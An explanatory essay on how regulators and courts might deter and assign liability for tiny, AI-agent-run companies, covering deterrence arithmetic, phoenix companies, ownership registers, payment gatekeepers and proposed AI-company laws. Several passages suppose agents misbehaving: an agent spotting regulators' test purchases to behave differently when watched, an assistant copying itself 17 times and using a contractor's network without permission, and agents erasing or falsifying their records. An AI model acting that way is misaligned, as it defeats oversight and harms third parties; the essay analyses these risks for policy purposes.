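Most rules depend on people obeying them without an inspection. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty deters someone who weighs the odds if the penalty times the chance of getting it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a shop can earn an extra $5,000 with fake reviews, and the regulator brings 200 cases a year.

| Firms | Cases a year | Chance of a case | Penalty needed |
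|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | $250,000 |
| 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% | $5 million |
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 2% | $250,000 |

With 20 times as many firms, a regulator needs 20 times the penalty or 20 times the cases to deter violations as well as before. Raising penalties soon stops working, because a one-person company with $20,000 in the bank can't pay $250,000, let alone $5 million. Its owner loses $20,000 either way, unless a court makes the owner pay personally.

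Each cheating firm is also less likely to face a case when more firms cheat. Suppose the regulator can tell who is cheating, can bring 200 cases, and can collect $20,000 from each firm it takes on. If 500 firms cheat, each has a 40% chance of a case and an expected loss of $8,000. If 2,000 cheat, the chance falls to 10% and the expected loss to $2,000. A firm that would gain between $2,000 and $8,000 by cheating would profit only when 2,000 firms cheat. A wave of dishonest newcomers can therefore tempt previously honest firms to cheat, even if the regulator brings as many cases as before.

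Apart from this calculation, many people obey the law because they think cheating is wrong or would hate their customers to find out. Those motives may be weaker for an owner who runs 400 shops under invented names.

### Closing one company and opening another

Closing a company is a severe punishment for an owner who has spent $300,000 fitting out a restaurant, but a mild one for the owner of an online shop that cost $1,000 to build. The shop's owner can dissolve the company and set up another, which lawyers call a phoenix company, to sell the same products under a new name.

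Some companies were reopening under new names to evade regulators long before AI. In August 2008, a bus crashed near Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. Regulators had ordered the operator, Angel Tours, off the road that June, and its owner had applied to operate again as Iguala Busmex. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later compared new bus and truck companies with older ones that had bad records, looking for shared names, addresses and other details. It found 1,136 suspicious applicants in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. About 18% of the suspicious companies were later in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new ones.

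An agent could make this comparison much less useful by giving each new shop its own address, phone number, writing style and web design. An honest seller who starts again still loses their reviews and returning customers, but a seller who relies on advertisements to strangers loses very little.

Several countries have tried to make penalties follow people from one company to the next. In the UK, a director of a company that went into insolvent liquidation generally can't use its name, or a similar one, for five years. Since 2021, UK officials have also been able to investigate directors of companies that were dissolved without formal insolvency. Australia gives every director a permanent identification number, partly to catch phoenix companies. These measures require the authorities to know that the same person is behind both companies.

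### Who is behind the company?

A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company. In 2021 the US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Supporters said the reports would help investigators uncover the abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. FinCEN had estimated that a simple company would spend about $85 on its first report.

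In March 2025 an interim rule exempted US companies and US citizens from beneficial ownership reporting. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption is permanent and that FinCEN will delete the information Americans have already filed. Foreign companies registered in the US still have to report their foreign owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement a burden on law-abiding small businesses. The law firm Butler Snow doubts in *FinCEN finalizes changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that the matter is closed for domestic companies, because the Act remains law and a future Treasury could write a stricter rule.

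An American who owns 400 American shops therefore doesn't have to tell FinCEN about any of them. Investigators can still get ownership details from banks, but they have to know which company to ask about and which bank to ask. A single list of owners would have let them start with a person's name and find the companies.

Since November 18, 2025, directors have had to verify their identities before their company can be registered at Companies House, the UK's company registry. People with significant control, the UK's term for beneficial owners, have 14 days after registration to do the same. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of existing companies have complied, and that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data.

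Identity verification came late. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed a verified identity, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). By November 11, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026). The register holds roughly five million companies, so the second group includes more than half a million.

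The first penalties were small. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes three directors whom a London court fined £80, £166 and £307 in September. With costs and a surcharge, they paid £197, £317 and £515. By Becker's rule, a 2% chance of a £317 penalty would deter only someone who stood to gain less than about £6. That may be enough for forgetful directors, because verification is free and they gain nothing by skipping it. It won't deter someone who hides their identity to commit fraud, though courts can also disqualify directors.

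Identity checks are a small burden for most honest founders. Companies House accepts a biometric passport or a UK photo driving licence online, along with a current address. In its own survey, 86% of customers found the process straightforward, though that figure may not include people who gave up. A founder without suitable documents may have to pay an authorised agent.

Verification shows that a director is a real person, but not that the director is in charge. Someone who wants to hide can pay 20 students to verify themselves and sign as directors. Having to hire them still makes 400 secret shops more expensive to run, and it gives investigators 20 people to question. The government has also delayed identity checks on people who file documents for companies until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification*.

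EU countries already keep registers of beneficial owners. In 2022 the EU's top court struck down the rule that opened them to the general public, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Newer EU rules give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering, while authorities keep full access. Most of the EU's common rules on who counts as a beneficial owner apply from July 2027, and the usual threshold is 25% ownership.

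### Enforcement through gatekeepers

A regulator that can't watch 200,000 companies may be able to watch the ten payment processors they all use. Governments already enforce many laws through such gatekeepers. Banks have to report suspicious transactions, and since 2006 US law has required payment companies to block payments for illegal online gambling. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires US marketplaces to verify the identity, tax number and bank account of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue a year.

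The approach works best where a trade depends on a few suppliers. In 2011, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues studied the business behind junk email by buying the advertised drugs, fake watches and software and following the payments. The sellers used thousands of websites and many domain registrars, but a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the products. A seller can replace a website in an hour, but finding a new bank willing to take such payments is much harder.

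Gatekeepers sometimes detect fraud that a regulator can't see. In 2024 US prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith with using AI to produce hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to stream them. He allegedly earned more than $10 million in royalties, spreading the plays over so many songs that none looked suspicious. The organisation that collects certain US streaming royalties noticed the pattern and stopped paying him in 2023, more than a year before the charges.

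Regulators can also punish gatekeepers who ignore wrongdoing. In June 2025 Paddle, a payment company used by many small software firms, agreed to pay $5 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it had processed payments for deceptive tech-support schemes. In the UK, accountants and other authorised agents who verify a director's identity are fully legally accountable for the check, according to ACCA's *Companies House identity verification*. An agent who does it badly can lose the right to file documents or face prosecution.

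Penalties like these can make gatekeepers too cautious. Suppose a processor earns $360 a year from a small shop. If one such shop in 1,000 is a fraud that would cost the processor $500,000 in penalties, the expected cost is $500 a shop. The processor would be better off refusing all 1,000, although 999 are honest. Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department investigation of banks and processors that served fraudulent merchants, had a similar effect. Critics said that during the operation, which ran from 2013 to 2017, banks responded by dropping lawful payday lenders and other unpopular businesses.

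Even a careful check rejects many honest founders when most applicants are honest. Suppose 200,000 founders apply for payment accounts and 5% are dishonest. A check that catches 90% of dishonest applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of honest ones would reject 9,000 dishonest applicants and 3,800 honest ones. If only 1% were dishonest, it would reject 1,800 dishonest applicants and 3,960 honest ones.

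When a payment processor freezes an account, it can hurt a solo founder, who may have no other account and need the money for rent, more than a large retailer, which can call its lawyers and use another processor in the meantime. Three safeguards would place a small burden on gatekeepers compared with the harm to founders: a stated reason, an appeal to a person, and a limit on how long the gatekeeper can hold the money. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires app stores and marketplaces to explain why they suspend a seller, and requires all but the smaller ones to run an appeal process. It doesn't cover ordinary payment processors.

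AI model providers could also act as gatekeepers, since they can see some of what their customers' agents do. They would catch careless rule-breakers, but a founder can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider monitoring it.

### Medvi and the weight-loss sellers

Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, a two-person seller of weight-loss drugs, with $20,000, according to *Code, Cash and Consequence*. Its outside suppliers also handled compliance, Drug Discovery and Development reports. Medvi had already made more than $401 million in sales when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent it a warning letter on February 20, 2026.

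Medvi's small size didn't exempt it from any important rule here, because the ban on misleading drug claims applies to companies of any size. The weakness was the delay in enforcement. When a company needed years and hundreds of staff to reach such sales, inspectors would have had more time to notice it, and more employees might have objected or complained.

Medvi disputes the warning. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* reports the company's claim that the letter concerned a website run by an affiliate, an outside marketing agency that was using old material. That may be true. Keeler (2026) describes a system in which affiliates do the marketing while shared networks handle prescriptions and pharmacy orders. Medvi was one of many nearly identical storefronts. When something goes wrong, each company can blame another, and an investigator has to work out who wrote the advertisement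 and who profited.

By March 2026 the FDA had sent similar letters to more than 70 telehealth companies, and at least 30% of them publicly named one of the same four medical groups as a partner. These figures are from STAT News, as cited in the blog post *The Man Who Built a Billion-Dollar Company Alone* (2026). If they are right, at least 21 sellers depended on four groups, and an inspector would learn more by visiting those groups than by checking each seller's website. The groups may have done nothing wrong, and their other clients include honest sellers.

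Companies didn't need AI to do any of this. Foley's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement* describes an FTC case against another telehealth company over hidden fees, fake before-and-after photos and a claim that customers lost 53 pounds on average. Such accusations are familiar in the weight-loss trade. AI makes the fake photos cheaper and lets fewer people run a much larger business.

### What AI could do for regulators

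Regulators can use AI too. In September 2025 the FDA said it would use AI to look for misleading drug advertisements. The French tax authority has used image-recognition software on aerial photographs to find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, which brought in about €10 million. Inspectors could never have visited every garden, and pools are hard to hide.

Screening could greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating, without adding cases. Suppose agents make a small test purchase from each of the 200,000 shops and, with the same accuracy as the payment check, flag 9,000 cheats and 3,800 honest shops. If the regulator takes its 200 cases from that list, about 141 will involve cheats. A cheat's chance of facing a case rises from 0.1% to 1.4%, and the penalty needed to deter a $5,000 gain falls from $5 million to about $356,000, which is still more than most tiny companies could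 pay. False alarms also do less harm than at a payment processor, because an honest shop gets a visit from an investigator instead of losing its account.

The harm is much greater if officials treat the flag as proof. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with an average from tax records, and sent them demands for money when the two didn't match. Many owed nothing, because their earnings had varied from week to week. The government later settled a lawsuit for about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Solo founders have irregular incomes too, so a similar system could easily mistake a good month for fraud.

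Dishonest sellers will also adapt. An agent running a dishonest shop could learn to recognise regulators' test purchases and send perfect goods for those orders. Regulators would then have to vary the names, cards and addresses they use, much as the shops do.

Courts and officials can also handle only so many cases. An agency can send 9,000 automated warnings in a day, and some sellers will correct their websites in response. But a penalty requires evidence, a chance for the seller to reply and usually a decision by a person. If agents write a long appeal for each of the 9,000 sellers and an official spends an hour on each one, the appeals alone will keep five people busy for a year.

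## Who is liable when software runs the company?

Someone who wins a case against an agent-run company still has to collect the money. The AI agent has none, so the company, and sometimes its owner, has to pay. But a company that cost $1,000 to build may hold almost nothing, and limited liability usually protects the owner's savings.

### The company answers for its agent

An AI agent is legally a tool, like a cash register. The company that uses it is a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. If the agent selling the hairdressing software offers a salon half price for two years and the salon accepts, the company normally has to honour the deal, even if no human saw the offer. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which computer programs can make binding contracts without human review. A company can sometimes get out of a deal that contains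 an obvious mistake, such as a price of one cent.

The law on harm to strangers is less settled. An employer generally pays when an employee injures someone while doing their job, even if it hired and trained the employee carefully. An AI agent isn't an employee, so a US court is more likely to ask whether the company was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it. If an online plant shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that lilies are safe for cats, the customer may have to show that a sensible owner would have tested the agent on that question.

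The owner of a limited company normally risks only what they put into it, but they are also liable for wrongs they commit themselves, such as writing a false advertisement, and for loans they guarantee. Founders who never set up a company are personally liable for all of the business's debts. In China, the popular label "one-person company" obscures this difference. Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026) summarises an article by Junhai Liu, a law professor at Renmin University, who found that some policy documents use the label for sole proprietorships as well as limited companies. Liu wants courts to distinguish the policy label from the legal category.

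Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount for bereaved travellers. In 2024 the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, 2026). The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

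Several early rulings concern the companies that supply the software. In May 2025 a federal judge let job applicants aged 40 and over sue Workday collectively for age discrimination, because its software screens applications for employers. The same month, a judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. The parties later agreed to settle. In March 2026 a judge in California ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon through customers' accounts, because Amazon had not authorized it, even though the customers had. An appeals court soon put that order on hold. None of these rulings was a final judgment, and all three defendants were much easier to find and sue than a solo founder whose company has no assets.

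From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective program will not have to prove that anyone was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost on a bad contract.

### Many companies with little money

Winning a lawsuit is worth little if the defendant can't pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance.

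Suppose a founder uses agents to run an online shop that sells imported heated blankets. The shop makes $20,000 a year and has a 5% chance each year of causing a fire that does $1 million of damage. A safety check that costs $5,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The check would save victims $40,000 a year on average, far more than it costs. But the founder can lose only the $10,000 the company holds, so the check would save the founder an average of just $400 a year, and the founder skips it.

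If the founder opens ten such shops, each in its own company, the founder expects to make about $195,000 a year, while the shops do $500,000 of damage on average, of which victims recover 1%. The founder would normally also lose a working business in a fire, but that matters little to someone who can build a replacement within days.

| Arrangement | Most the founder can lose in one fire | What the check saves the founder | Does the founder buy it? |
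|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop in a company with $10,000 | $10,000 | $400 | No |
| All ten shops in one company with $100,000 | $100,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Each company must hold $150,000 | $150,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Founder personally liable, with $400,000 in total | $400,000 | $16,000 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $1 million | The premium | $40,000 in lower premiums | Yes |

Owners divided risky businesses this way long before AI. In a case that New York's highest court decided in 1966, a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued the owner, who had spread his cabs over ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. On the facts the pedestrian had presented, the court refused to let him pursue the owner personally, because dividing up a business and carrying only the minimum insurance was not enough.

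Courts can ignore the company and make its owner pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually want evidence of fraud, or of an owner who treated the company's money as their own. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 US cases found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, but it left out the many victims who never sued. Agents could weaken this remedy, because poor records often help a claimant, and an agent can keep separate accounts for 400 companies without mixing them up. Under China's company law, a sole shareholder is liable for the company's debts unless they can prove that its property is separate from their own. The version in force since July 2024 also lets creditors pursue sister companies that an owner has used to dodge a debt.

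Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can tell safe shops from dangerous ones. A premium covering the expected damage would be $50,000 without the check and $10,000 with it. The founder would make $5,000 a year with the check and lose $30,000 without it, so every shop would either become safer or close. But insurers have few past claims to help them price agents' mistakes, and since January 2026 they have been able to use standard US policy forms to exclude harm from generative AI.

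A minimum asset requirement would change the founder's decision once each company had to hold more than $125,000. It would also stop a school cook with a harmless menu planner from starting a company, unless lawmakers limited the requirement to dangerous trades. If the company held $125,000, the victim of a $1 million fire would still recover only an eighth of the loss.

Making owners personally liable needs no money up front. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that shareholders should lose limited liability for harm to outsiders. A bank that lends to a thinly funded company can ask for a guarantee or charge more interest, but a family whose house burns down because of the company had no chance to bargain. Personal liability has little effect on an owner with no savings, though, and an honest founder might avoid a useful but slightly risky business for fear of losing their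 home.

### Can a company have no human at all?

Piercing the veil is useless if there is nobody behind it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law already allows this. The argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. The method in Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) has four steps:

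1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's private rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

The fourth step is the weak one. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left, even if a literal reading of the statute might allow it. Bayern therefore offers a version that never leaves a company without a member. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Scherer has conceded that he sees no provision that would obviously prevent this. US corporate law usually stops a corporation from voting its own shares through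 another company it controls, but typical LLC statutes have no such rule. One permissive state would be enough, since other states generally follow the law of the state where a company is registered on the company's internal affairs.

In practice, a company doesn't need to be ownerless for software to run it. Bayern pointed out on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that a single cooperative human can own an LLC and leave every decision to software. A court could still order the owner to appear and could hold them responsible for their own actions. But if the owner never looks at the company, it operates from day to day as it would without an owner.

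In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), then a law professor at UCLA, is alarmed by the same possibility. LoPucki doubts that an LLC can exist for long without members but accepts that the two-company version would work, and expects such companies to do best in crime, because software cannot go to prison. A founder might also set one up to run a charity that follows its donor's instructions more faithfully than people would. Governments would struggle to control these companies, since they often don't know who is behind a company, and a company can move its registration to wherever the rules are loosest. Governments also earn money from registering companies. Fees and taxes on companies made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004.

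A company without a human owner would still have to pay for its computing. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' December 2026 experiment lost money, so few ownerless companies could support themselves honestly yet, though fraud may be more profitable. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an easier abuse, in which one company creates another to break the law and then dissolve, leaving nobody to answer for it.

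Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, have updated the warning for today's agents. In a scenario that Markovic recounts, one group runs thousands of companies registered in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises organisations governed by software. When a regulator acts against one company, the group challenges the action in court, moves the money to sister companies and registers new ones. The companies can face nothing worse than a fine or dissolution. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent, because the evidence might be spread over millions of pages of an agent's written reasoning.

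### Bans and new kinds of company

At least four US states, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, bar AI systems from becoming legal persons, according to Markovic. The bans prevent a chatbot from owning a house in its own name, but a company run by a chatbot can still buy one because it is an ordinary company.

Delaware, home to nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, may go the other way. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a proposal to let AI agents serve as legal managers of a new kind of company. As of November 19, 2026, the bill had cleared a legislative subcommittee but had not been introduced in the General Assembly.

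The June text, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow a supervised trial of about two and a half years, in which each company would have one owner and an AI manager that the owner must be able to switch off. The terms for the owner resemble the minimum-assets remedy. The company must hold a set amount of cash, and its assets must exceed its debts by at least that amount. In return, the owner is not liable merely because the company was the owner's instrument. The owner loses this protection if the company was short of capital when it did the harm, if the owner used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or if the owner should have known that the company was operating outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that the bill is meant to protect owners from liability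 for what the AI does.

The draft also presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends any consequence a reasonable person would have foreseen. A prosecutor would therefore not have to search millions of pages for evidence of intent.

How well the bill protects victims depends on an amount that the Secretary of State has yet to set. At $10,000, the blanket seller would still skip the safety check. Only companies can apply for the trial, so a founder would own the AI company through another company, and a victim would have to get past the limited liability of both. However, the applicant must also prove that it has enough capital.

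One clause could be much tougher on the owner. It requires the owner to keep adding money so that the company's assets exceed its debts, and a creditor can enforce that duty. Read literally, the clause might make the owner cover a $1 million judgment, since the judgment is a debt. But under another clause, the owner is not personally liable for the company's debts. A court would have to reconcile the two unless lawmakers did so first.

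President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a bill for AI-operated companies in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Despite that title, the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

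Liability is hardest to assign when no human did anything obviously wrong. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the change.

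Suppose the same thing happened in a solo founder's office and cost the contractor $1 million. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign responsibility. One is to require a registered person or company to answer for everything an agent does. The contractor would know whom to sue, and the founder would have a reason to choose careful agents and limit their powers. Hydari and Muzaffar think some tasks stay inside firms because someone must answer for the work, and this rule would extend that requirement to every agent.

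Hadfield and Koh see a legal obstacle to holding people responsible for what their AI agents do. Few areas of law impose liability for what someone could neither foresee nor prevent, and a person who acts through a human representative is normally bound only by what the representative had, or seemed to have, authority to do. An instruction such as "make $1 million" sets hardly any limits on that authority. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human with real control over it, but they admit that they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person.

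Registering the agents themselves would help to trace what happened. Hoel and Aguirre propose a national registry with IDs like licence plates, each linked to a human supervisor. Hadfield and Koh add that records of past conduct would let others refuse to deal with an agent that had broken contracts. But they ask whether one accidental breach should count for ever, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. Such IDs also suit cars better than programs, because a program can make many short-lived copies of itself. Registration alone does not decide who pays, and if the records show that nobody was careless, the contractor may still bear the loss.

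Hadfield and Koh also discuss making agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize. Arbel and colleagues develop a version called the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Every official act needs a digital certificate that ties it to the A-corp and so to its owners. The owners would pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and otherwise the A-corp would pay from its own funds. Arbel and colleagues argue that this could also deter the agents, because an agent needs money to buy computing power whatever its goal, and a fine would leave it with less. The managing agents would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose agents chose badly would lose their money and disappear.

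That argument works only if agents plan ahead and keep the same goal long enough for a fine to deter them, and developers can't be sure that theirs do. Arbel and colleagues claim only that agents act as if they had goals, not that they are conscious. They also think too few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, so the law would have to require them.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Delaware's capital requirement and the A-corp's own funds are meant to solve this problem, but they protect victims only up to the amount the entity holds.

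If the founder has $400,000 and the agent's company has $150,000, the contractor's $1 million loss would fall as follows.

| Rule | Founder pays | Agent's company pays | Contractor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, if nobody was careless | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A human answers for everything the agent does | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Registered agents, with no change in liability | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
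| A-corp, if the owner could not have prevented it | $0 | $150,000 | $850,000 |

Insurance could cover the whole loss, but a liability policy pays only when the law makes somebody liable, so the law would have to impose liability even when nobody was careless. No one can predict which founder's agent will cause such an accident, but insurance would spread the cost. If one $1 million accident happened each year among 10,000 insured founders, each would pay $100 a year plus a share of the insurer's expenses.
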